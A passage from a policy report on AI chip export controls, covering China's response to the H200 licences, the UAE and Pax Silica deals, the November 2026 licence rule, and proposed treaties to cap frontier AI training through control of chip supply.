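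The refusal also suggests that Beijing expects a long contest over AI, or at least did while its companies could still rent American chips abroad. A government that expected AI to settle who dominates the world within two or three years would want every chip immediately, and would gain little from a chip industry that matures around 2030. The November 2026 rule has largely ended those rentals. If Beijing now releases the chips in Hong Kong, its earlier restraint probably depended on having another source.

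### What Chinese leaders want from AI

China's official documents mostly describe AI as a way to make the whole economy more productive. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70% use of AI devices and software agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan covers industry, science, consumer services and government. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that AI development should focus strongly on applications.

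The same documents also treat AI as a contest between states. The 2017 national AI plan called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The party's 2022 congress called for faster development of "intelligent" combat forces. The party's October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan promised "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. These documents present chipmaking as an ability China must have, whatever it uses the chips for.

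Chinese leaders only occasionally mention systems that match or surpass people in all areas. In April 2023 the Politburo said that China should attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". ChatGPT had appeared five months earlier, so the second meaning is quite plausible.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese state race to superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race could help start one. The congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission took the opposite view in 2024 and recommended an American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. The commission offered little public evidence that Beijing had such a programme.

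William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University make a better case for Chinese ambition in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025). They describe state-backed institutes in Wuhan that plan to use AI throughout the city and let it learn from that experience, to reach general intelligence with less reliance on ever-larger language models. If they are right, widespread use of AI is not evidence that China has given up on the most powerful kind, because some of its researchers may see that use as a way to get there.

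Company heads are more open about their aims. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that general AI was a certainty and that superintelligence was the final goal. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek to pursue general AI, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. These companies need the state's permission to import chips, and the state has approved far fewer than they asked for.

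On balance, the evidence suggests that Beijing sees AI as extremely important but does not expect one system to decide everything. If so, it would care most about V, the uses a club would permit, and about not depending on the United States. But official texts are a weak guide to secret military plans, and leaders can change their minds quickly. An American breakthrough that visibly altered the military balance would probably make S much larger within months.

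### How far Chinese models trail

The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek estimated a gap of three to six months in its report on V4.

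The last two estimates differ partly because developers choose which tests to report and usually do well on those. All three compare models that are available for testing, so they miss any unreleased models that American companies use internally.

China is much further behind the United States in compute than in model performance. Phillips-Robins cites estimates that American firms would produce at least twenty times as many chips as Chinese ones in 2025, adjusted for performance, and at least fifty times as many in 2026. Chinese developers have stayed close with a small fraction of the hardware, partly through better algorithms, as Chatham House emphasises, and partly through American technology. A statement by the chairmen of two congressional committees, published by the House Intelligence Committee (2026), lists smuggling, remote access, and distillation (training a model on a stronger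 model's answers) as ways they obtain that technology.

The chairmen concluded that the controls had strengthened the American lead. This is hard to check because Epoch's comparison begins in 2023, after the controls began, and nobody knows how close Chinese models would be to American ones without them. Chinese developers consistently tell interviewers that the shortage of chips is the main thing slowing them down. This supports the chairmen's conclusion, though developers who want more chips have a reason to say so.

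A gap of about eight months means that q, China's chance of reaching frontier AI outside a club, is far from zero, but q depends on leaks that the United States could partly close. Distillation needs a leading model to copy from, so it helps a country follow the leader closely but does much less to help it overtake. China is therefore much more likely to match last year's American model than to be first. Matching matters more if Beijing wants AI for its economy, and being first if it wants an advantage that no rival has.

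### Why this was not a refusal to join

The American controls came with no list of steps China could take to have them lifted, whereas India and Pakistan could have ended the denial of nuclear supplies by accepting inspections and giving up the bomb. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said shortly before the controls began that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced chips. China could not satisfy that aim by accepting limits on its AI, because importing the chips would still have narrowed the lead.

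The H200 licences are the closest Washington has come to offering China chips in return for limits on frontier AI, but their conditions applied mostly to companies and did not stop a Chinese company from training the most powerful model it could. China has never had to choose between the chips and unrestricted frontier AI, so its behaviour cannot show which it would prefer.

The case shows that China can bear this penalty for at least four years without abandoning its programme, and that its government values H200-class chips less than the offer's designers assumed. A club would probably have to offer something better. Chipmaking equipment would be more attractive to Beijing because it helps China make its own chips, but suppliers would hesitate because each machine they delivered would weaken the club's future penalty. In April 2026, however, a House committee advanced a bill to limit China's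 access to that equipment further, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

### Using the chips as a bargaining counter

After Trump approved the H200, Phillips-Robins proposed releasing the chips slowly. The Commerce Department can set the number of chips in each licence and the date it expires, so it could hold back each batch until China made progress on something Washington wanted, such as shipments of rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need. A few hundred thousand chips would leave the American lead in compute largely intact. With unrestricted sales, China would buy over two million chips in a year and cut the American advantage in installed compute from more than tenfold to between 1.2 and 5 times, according to an estimate he cites from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

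Phillips-Robins did not suggest asking for limits on AI, but the same method could be used for that. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposes something similar. Once a coalition of democracies was far enough ahead, it would offer its rivals a share of AI's benefits if they stopped competing with it. China would be joining after the coalition had already won, and Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that it would see the benefits as another form of dependence.

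One objection is that Washington has already given away its leverage. Phillips-Robins himself noted that Trump seemed to have won nothing from China in return for access to the H200. Trump had secured a trade truce six weeks earlier without offering any chips. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July 2026 that Trump had weakened the safeguards by turning export controls into a bargaining chip.

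Others think that the chips are too dangerous to trade. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January that China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia could sell to it freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). His committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would require licences for such exports. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, supported the complaint that the bill would weaken the president's position against China, according to Mollenkamp's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. A president who cannot easily lift the controls can threaten more convincingly to keep them, but can less convincingly promise to remove them if China agrees to something.

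Chatham House doubts that chip controls can apply enough pressure, and argues that frequent policy changes leave allies such as the Netherlands and Japan unable to plan. Phillips-Robins shares the concern about allies, since Washington had persuaded them to give up sales to China on security grounds and then sold China chips itself. Any single offer of chips would also soon lose leverage. Huawei expects to match the H200 in late 2027, so Washington would have to offer newer chips every year or two to keep the same influence.

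As an alternative, Chatham House recommends controlling several things at once, including the compute available for training, access to finished models, and who can buy cloud services. Evading all of these controls is harder than evading one. Combining them would strengthen the penalty but would not give China a reason to join an agreement.

China has had more success withholding its own exports. In October 2025 it announced sweeping rare earth export controls. Within weeks it suspended them for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to thousands of subsidiaries of listed companies. Each side had something the other needed soon and could not quickly replace. When the United States issued the November 2026 rule days before Xi and Trump were due to meet, China again threatened countermeasures and called the restrictions "typical economic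 coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

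## The Gulf states, India and Singapore, which were offered chips on conditions

Washington has never told China which limits on AI would get it more chips, but it has set conditions for many friendlier countries on security, resale to China and political alignment. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted a demanding set of these conditions. No government is publicly known to have agreed to cap the capabilities of its own AI, and Washington does not appear to have asked for such a cap.

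### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, five days before leaving office. It came closer than any other official policy to a club built on access to chips. At the time, smugglers were moving chips to China through third countries, and American cloud companies wanted to build data centres wherever power was cheap. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American exports and gaining leverage over countries that might side with either superpower.

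Officials sorted the world into three tiers, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, explains.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands | No cap |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Singapore, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Capped, with more for those that met conditions |
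| Bottom | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | Licences normally refused |

Importers in the middle tier could get more chips by accepting more conditions. The limits below are in units of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 per company per year | Notify the US government |
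| National allocation | About 50,000 in total through 2027 | Ordinary licensing |
| Larger national allocation | About 100,000 in total through 2027 | An agreement between the two governments |
| Approved local company | About 100,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 by the end of 2027 | Strict security and fewer Chinese suppliers |
| Approved American cloud company | 7% of its AI computing power in any one country | 19 requirements, from vetting staff to protecting model weights |

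The national allocation was less generous than it looked. The rule measured chips by performance, so a country that waited until 2027 to buy would have received far fewer of them. By CSIS's conversion, 50,000 H100s equal about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,000 of its GB300s, both from the later Blackwell generation.

The stated aim was to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule put at 10^26 FLOP. The national cap alone would not have achieved this at first. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at peak, so 50,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would reach 10^26 in about two months. But many companies would have shared the allocation, and the frontier would have advanced. Even approved companies could not build the largest data centres in most of the world, and they could send the weights of the most powerful models only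 to companies from the top tier.

This capped what middle-tier countries could build, but they were never asked to agree to it. The cap would have applied whether or not a government accepted the conditions, and a government that rejected them all would have broken no promise by trying to get past it. The reward for complying also worked against a limit on capability, because a company that met the security rules could have had 320,000 H100s, more than six times its whole country's basic allocation, with no obligation to train smaller models on them. In terms of the participation condition, the rule did not require the state to give up any of its strategic stake S, and it raised q, the state's chance of achieving it.

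Middle-tier governments objected mainly to their rank. India and Israel complained about being left out of the top tier, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which also notes that the rule gave countries no way to move up. CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most, because its data centre capacity was projected to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to 3,500 in 2027, partly to serve ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The UAE stood to gain, because it had previously needed a licence for any purchase.

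The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule, so no government had to decide whether to meet the conditions. The complaints show that states resented the ranking, but they are poor evidence of how many would have refused the chips.

### What the Gulf states gave for their chips

The Trump administration preferred to bargain with countries one at a time, and its most detailed bargain is with the UAE. Biden's officials had spent months helping to arrange a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42, but had failed to reach a wider agreement between the US and UAE governments. In May 2025 the two countries agreed on a framework for cooperation in AI.

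The UAE accepted American security conditions, removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports equivalent to as many as 35,000 Blackwell chips to one Emirati and one Saudi company. Less is public about what Saudi Arabia promised.

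By CSIS's conversion, 35,000 Blackwell chips are equivalent to between 80,000 and 133,000 H100s, depending on the model. If the figure is a total for both companies, it is close to the 100,000 that the two countries together could have imported under the Diffusion Rule without special conditions. In that case, the Gulf states gave more in return for a similar number of chips, although they could hope for further approvals.

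The UAE's investment pledge is more than twice its annual output, but it is a smaller sacrifice than its size suggests. The money buys American assets that the UAE will own, and a country with large savings would have invested some of it in the United States anyway. Removing Huawei's equipment was a more lasting concession because it reduced s, the share of its needs that the UAE could meet without the United States.

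A state that gives up its alternative suppliers is easier to pressure later. In the invented example from the first part of the report, access to the chips is worth 60 to a state that can replace 40% of their value elsewhere. If the state drops its Chinese suppliers and can then replace only 10%, access is worth 90. With a stake of 1,000, it would then accept a cap on its AI unless it thought it had more than a 9% chance of success by refusing, compared with 6% before. A government that foresaw this would ask for a long-term supply contract before dropping those suppliers.

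In July 2026 the UAE received much better terms. The new rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the country into the group of America's most trusted trading partners for many military and industrial goods. For advanced chips, though, the Commerce Department removed the licence requirement only for certain recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies
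- approved American AI companies and their subsidiaries, which Baker McKenzie reports include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. The two Emirati companies' approval expires on 6 April 2027, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* (2026). To keep it after that date, they must become American companies or apply again.

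This is a remarkable condition for a state that wants its own AI, because a government that fears dependence on a foreign supplier would normally want to keep its leading AI company under its own law. The UAE may have decided that it already depended so heavily on American chips that the company's nationality mattered less, or it may expect its investors to keep control after the move.

The Commerce Department justified the better terms mostly by the UAE's usefulness as a partner. It cited the country's help against Iran, its investments in the United States and its own export controls, which an American officer stationed there helps monitor. None of these reasons concerns the danger of advanced AI. In 2008, the United States backed India's exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rules for similar reasons.

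All the public figures for the Gulf are ceilings on what companies may buy. Neither the July rule nor Fudan's account of the November approval gives the number of chips delivered. China's experience with the H200 is a reason not to treat approvals as deliveries, although the Gulf governments, unlike Beijing, want the chips to arrive.

### A draft price for frontier-scale computing power

The Commerce Department considered extending the Gulf approach to the whole world. Bloomberg reported on the draft rule on 5 March 2026, and the administration withdrew it about a week later. Fudan University reconstructs the rule's terms from press reports. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 GB300 chips would have faced light checks. Larger buyers would have needed advance approval, and might have had to describe their customers and admit American inspectors to their data centres.

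The top tier began at 200,000 GB300s for a single buyer, which is enough to train today's most advanced models. A buyer at that level would have had to invest in the American AI industry, and its government would have had to give security assurances. The draft, as reported, set no limit on the models the buyer could train. Some officials were therefore willing to consider selling a foreign company enough chips to train frontier AI in return for investment and security assurances.

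The draft is weak evidence of American policy, because a White House official told Axios that it did not reflect the president's views. People who favour controls also criticised it. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, thought it could help prevent diversion but worried that the administration would use such broad licensing to bargain with allies.

Three days after withdrawing the draft, the administration moved ahead with a programme to export American AI in packages that combine chips, models, security and applications. These packages could meet much of a country's everyday need for AI without giving it the means to train a frontier model. A club that wanted to limit training would need to offer something similar. But countries that buy the American packages do not have to give up training in return.

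### What Pax Silica's members signed

India and Singapore dealt with Washington mainly through Pax Silica, the American initiative on supply chains. Singapore was among the seven countries that signed its founding declaration in December 2025, according to Azernews. India joined in February 2026, about a year after it complained about the Diffusion Rule.

On 15 November 2026 some of the members signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration. Reports differ on who signed it. NDTV, relying on the Financial Times, lists nine countries and leaves out Singapore. The State Department's text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), names ten:

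- the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea
- India and Singapore
- Israel, Qatar and the UAE

*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that the caption of an official photograph gives the same ten names. Singapore therefore almost certainly signed. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow a week later.

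The signatories declared it "a shared endeavor" to protect sensitive technologies and the infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, such as ports, power supplies and data networks. Sensitive technologies are those that would give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The signatories also agreed to set up working groups, and The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists five proposed subjects: policies that encourage innovation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure hubs for them, and the security of AI itself.

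Some press accounts make the commitments sound firmer than they are. Business Today reports that the declaration commits its signatories to strengthening safeguards against theft and illicit transfer. The declaration calls this a shared responsibility and stresses cooperation in enforcing each country's existing policies, but it sets no standard that members must meet. Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* describes a joint list of technologies to protect, but the declaration only defines the kinds of technology that would belong on such a list, without naming any.

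The text repeatedly refers to "super intelligence", a term President Trump had ordered the US government to use in place of "artificial intelligence". A footnote explains that some participants mean only artificial intelligence by it. The wording could mislead readers into thinking that the signatories had agreed on something about systems more capable than people.

Members received no promise of chips, only a general recognition of the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". They gave up little and got little in return, like members of climate clubs that set no targets. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* suggests that the test will be whether partners' access to chips and minerals changes. Access to chips worsened within the week for one of the ten countries.

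### The licence rule of the same week

On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced that companies would need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The day before, Singapore had signed a declaration on protecting such technologies from illicit transfer. The rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the reason as "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

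The five joined about 40 countries for which exporters already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the concern is that chips could pass through these countries to places such as China.

| Country | Signed the declaration | Treatment of advanced chips after 19 November |
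|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | New licence requirement, with an exemption for American companies |
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | No | Same as Singapore |
| UAE | Yes | Licence required, except for the government and approved companies |
| India | Yes | Not among the five countries |

Singapore therefore gained no exemption by signing. The only general exemption for the five countries is for companies headquartered in the United States. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it depends on monthly reports. An American cloud company can keep expanding in Singapore, while a Singaporean competitor must apply for a licence to buy the same chips.

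The UAE's better treatment dates from its July deal, so the declaration was not the reason for it either. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the UAE among the destinations newly covered in November, but the July rule had already kept the licence requirement for most buyers there. The rule does not give Pax Silica membership as a reason for leaving a country out, so India was probably left off the list because its smuggling risk was judged to be lower.

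Israel signed the declaration too, and another part of the rule hurt its chip designers. Factories now need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the designer has American approval or counts as "authorized". Israeli companies cannot qualify as authorized, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those not yet approved.

The rule also makes foreign data centres help with enforcement. A supplier must find out who a data centre's customers are and whether Chinese companies own or control them. If the data centre refuses to answer, the supplier is presumed to know that the use is forbidden. Operators cannot avoid the threshold for serving Chinese companies by splitting the work among linked sites. Operators that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Computing power used only for recommending products or content is exempt.

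If a government tolerates evasion of American chip controls, the Commerce Department says it will consider restricting the country's exports to the United States, requiring more licences for chips, lowering the country's status under American export rules and blacklisting particular companies. Restricting exports would be close to Nordhaus's tariff, but Washington would use it to punish lax enforcement of its China policy. A country could avoid all these penalties and still train any model it had the chips for.

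Singapore may gain from its membership later. The Commerce Department is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the working groups have barely begun. But the State Department convened the signing, whereas the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the licence rule, according to Katten. A state deciding whether to join an AI club would want to know that the officials who promised it chips also controlled the licences.

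### Whether any of these states accepted a limit on its own AI

The UAE gave up the most, but its known concessions leave it free to train the most capable model it can. The licence rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips abroad, and it does not prohibit an Emirati or Singaporean company from training one for itself. Licence terms are usually secret, so a private promise to limit training is possible. But it would do little for an AI club, since other members could not count on it when deciding whether to restrain themselves.

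The requirement that G42 and Core42 become American companies could indirectly lead to a limit on their AI training. The US government would have more direct authority over them, as it did over Anthropic when it ordered the company to cut off foreign access to its best models in June 2026. If Congress later capped training runs in the United States, the cap would probably cover both companies. The UAE would then have accepted a limit that it had no say in setting.

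For now, the physical limits on these countries matter more. An Emirati company cannot train a model that needs more chips than Washington will approve. But a state that has made no promise is free to pool its chips with other countries, use more efficient algorithms or buy from another supplier, and the United States can only respond by restricting supply again. Restricting supply controls one input, and the strength of that control depends on s and q staying low.

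These cases resemble the least demanding version of Nordhaus's climate club, which almost every region joins because membership requires so little. They show that states will accept inspections, drop some Chinese suppliers and move a company's headquarters to get chips, but not how many would give up frontier AI. The UAE has spent heavily on AI and would presumably demand much more for giving it up than it received for removing Huawei's equipment. Singapore might agree more readily because it is small and has little prospect of leading the field, but it would have reason to ask why it gained so little from signing the last document.

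### Whether they will build alternatives or turn to China

CSIS warned in 2025 that middle-tier states would not accept permanent dependence on Washington. It thought it would be more disruptive for several of them to jointly build a modest set of chips, data centres and models, good enough for most purposes and free of American control, than for them to drift towards China, which was the usual fear. It argued that forbidding a country to compete is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to win. Carnegie also expected a government that demanded too much to lose customers to China.

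The warning applies even if these countries never reach the frontier, because a country with no serious plan to build frontier AI can still drop out once it can meet its ordinary needs without the club. Suppose a state has a stake of 200 in frontier AI and thinks it has a 5% chance of succeeding alone, so the attempt is worth 10. It would easily accept a cap in exchange for chips worth 60 more than its substitutes. If local chips and open-weight models later replace 90% of what the club supplies, membership is worth only 10, and the burden of inspections is enough to make the state leave.

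So far most of the movement has been towards American terms. The UAE removed Chinese equipment, and India joined the American group despite its complaint. The Vanguard USA reports that, shortly before the November rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia had signed neither Pax Silica's founding declaration nor the new one, so the threat of losing chips may have influenced it more than membership influenced the signatories.

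China's own chip shortage partly explains that pattern, because it has left Huawei with few good chips to sell abroad. If Huawei matches the H200 as planned and production grows enough to meet Chinese demand and leave some for export, Gulf and Asian buyers will have a more realistic second supplier. The warning about Chinese chips is therefore more plausible for the end of the decade than for 2026.

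Chinese models are a more immediate alternative, since anyone can download the open-weight ones. CSIS pointed out that the Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of powerful models trained on American chips unless their developers published them. That gave middle-tier countries a reason to favour open models, and Chinese developers were already among the leading publishers of open models. The Trump administration has since dropped the control on weights, but free models still lower the value of any access to American models that a club could offer.

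India is the most likely of these countries to build its own substitutes, because it has a large home market and many engineers. Sagar Sai, a policy expert quoted by NDTV, says India should use its partnerships to develop domestic capabilities and depend less on others. India did this with nuclear reactors, but it already had the reactor design, and advanced chip factories are harder to build. American supplies will therefore probably matter to India for many years.

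The November rule is in force, so it will test the warning better than the Diffusion Rule could. The first licence refusals in Singapore or Malaysia will show whether companies there find other suppliers, move their orders to American cloud providers, or wait. A refusal would also harm Washington more than it did in 2025, because every country on the list has now seen that it can be added without notice and, in Singapore's case, a day after signing.

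## A US–China agreement to stop superintelligence, and how to penalise those who hold the inputs

Washington has asked foreign buyers of its chips for inspections, investment and distance from China, but has not asked them to cap their AI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want every country to accept a cap, beginning with the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades.

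The treaty depends on the United States and China, the two countries that are hardest to penalise. The United States dominates the supply of chips, and China has already gone four years without the best ones.

### What the draft treaty would require

| Activity | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
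| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalent chips together | Only at monitored sites |
| Research towards more capable general AI | Banned |
| Using existing AI, and building narrow systems such as self-driving cars | Allowed |

The ban starts far below the frontier. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the limit, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they think setting it too high would do enormous harm. Negotiators could change the limit.

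The 16-chip rule would slow secret projects. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would take 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about five years to perform 10^24.

Better algorithms would undo this protection, so the draft restricts research as well. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take 3.7 × 10^22 after three years, and the same 16 chips could produce it in 67 days. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could track it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* points out that the United States might struggle to pass such a ban, because software resembles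 speech and restricting it could conflict with the First Amendment.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Inspectors would locate existing chips, follow new ones from the factory and check what they were running. Members would withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from countries outside the treaty. If one of those countries still pursued superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work, which could include sabotage or military force.

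### Whether other countries would follow

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. Some would join because they understood the danger, and others to gain security and access to AI infrastructure. Economic sanctions could persuade the rest.

This is plausible for most countries. A buyer that the US refuses today can hope to buy Chinese chips, but it would have no other supplier if both countries were members. In the invented example from the first part of the report, losing every substitute raises the high-stakes state's break-even chance from 6% to 10%. Few governments would rate their chances that high if both superpowers were trying to stop them.

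The closest precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union drafted together. The three countries that never joined all feared enemies in their own regions. The superintelligence treaty would address India's fears better, since China would have to stop too.

A US–China agreement would still preserve an inequality, because countries with leading models could go on using them while the others could not train their own to match. The others' willingness to accept this would depend on whether the leaders sold them access on terms their governments could trust. Trump made the offer of access less attractive in November 2026, when he said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

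A few refusals to join would matter more than in a climate club. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Their prediction also assumes that both leading governments are already very worried about superintelligence. They write that the treaty must accommodate the two countries' strategic interests, and admit that in mid-2025 neither was concerned enough to stop. They foresee that even after joining, leaders will one day weigh the risk that somebody's secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

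### How the Secure Chips Agreement differs

Haydn Belfield, the Cambridge researcher who proposed the Secure Chips Agreement, would start with American allies and leave agreements with adversaries until last. An international agency, growing out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, would test frontier models and later audit data centres. Each advanced chip would have a unique identifier in a registry, with random audits to follow and eventually controls built into the chips. Countries that the agency did not certify could not import advanced chips.

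Belfield asks countries to regulate frontier training, whereas Scher and colleagues would ban it. His threshold would start at 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times higher than theirs, and he expects it to rise. Only developers training above the threshold would face extra rules. They would eventually have to assess the risks before training, and regulators could refuse permission.

This difference changes how chips work as an incentive. Suppose a state values building frontier AI at 1,000, and has a 5% chance of success without the club's chips and a 20% chance with them, even under regulation. Joining raises the expected value of its attempt from 50 to 200, on top of the ordinary benefits, and a state with a larger stake gains more. Under the treaty to stop superintelligence, a state would have to give up its attempt in exchange for the chips, so a larger stake makes it less willing to join.

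The drawback is that Belfield's agreement might stop very little. A certified member could train ever larger models as long as its regulator was satisfied, and regulators would judge systems with tests that researchers still consider immature.

Belfield makes a good case that denying countries chips could work better than denying them nuclear goods did. Each of the goods that the nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. But he assumes that larger training runs will keep producing better models. He concedes that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, reduced the need for huge data centres.

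He wrote in September 2024 and hoped to build on national rules such as the American executive order that then required developers to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order four months later, so the plan now has less to build on.

### Who could deny inputs to the United States

If other countries applied Belfield's import rule to everyone, it would cover the United States, which designs most advanced AI chips but buys many of them from factories in Taiwan. It would be hard to find anyone willing to enforce the rule.

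China has tried withholding materials. Its rare earth controls helped it win a one-year suspension of some American trade restrictions in 2025. It also banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minor metals used in electronics and weapons. Beijing suspended that ban, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

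Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the 2025 truce that China's leverage over rare earths would last 12 to 24 months at most, because the United States would find other suppliers, according to Euro2day's *Mπέσεντ*. He had an obvious reason to play down the threat, and mines and refineries often take longer to build than politicians promise. Even so, a penalty that fades within a few years is poorly suited to enforcing a halt that might last decades. China has also used its rare earth controls to get relief from trade measures, and there is no sign it has ever asked for limits on American AI in return.

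The American government could deny chips to American developers far more easily than any foreigner could. Belfield suggests that governments should let companies accumulate large numbers of chips only if they submit to oversight. That would control the companies but would not restrain a president who wanted them to go faster.

By contrast, a new club could threaten China with little beyond the loss of older equipment, spare parts and remote access, because China's suppliers already withhold their best chips and machines. Beijing has also turned away many of the American chips on offer.

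### What a coalition of suppliers could do

Four governments friendly to Washington have firms that the American chip industry cannot quickly replace.

| Place | What its firms supply | When a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips that American companies design | Within months |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory in those chips | Within months |
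| Japan | Light-sensitive coatings for making chips, and many of the machines | Months for coatings, years for machines |
| Netherlands | ASML is the only maker of machines that print circuits with extreme-ultraviolet light | Years, because factories keep the machines they have |

Because a chip needs all of these supplies, any one of the four could in principle stop production alone. A coalition would therefore mainly serve to spread the American retaliation across its members, since one small country could hardly bear it.

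US retaliation could be severe. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have defence treaties with the United States, and Taiwan depends on it for arms and for any hope of help against China. In 1976, South Korea gave up a nuclear reprocessing plant partly to protect its relationship with Washington. It seems very unlikely to risk that relationship now to make Washington give up frontier AI, unless its government feared superintelligence more than North Korea.

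Washington also has influence over these companies. ASML builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. American export rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology, which is why TSMC and Samsung paused some shipments to China in November 2026. A coalition that wanted to use these factories against the United States would first have to free them from American control, which could take many years.

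The coalition would also have to decide how to treat China. If it cut off only the United States, it would help China win the race. If it cut off both, the United States would bear most of the loss because it gets far more from these suppliers. American firms would lose most of their chip supply, while Huawei would keep its own much smaller output. American leaders would probably see even an equal cutoff as an attempt to help China. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and would hardly accept it as an enforcer.

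The suppliers could be more useful after the two leaders had agreed to stop. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues already relies on the small number of chip factories to track new chips. It could go further and require those factories to stop deliveries to any member that broke the limits, including the United States. This would let the laggard punish a leader that broke its word, which it otherwise couldn't do. Washington would have to give up its power to overrule the suppliers, which it would do only if it wanted the treaty to last.

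### Whether great powers have given up weapons they could not replace

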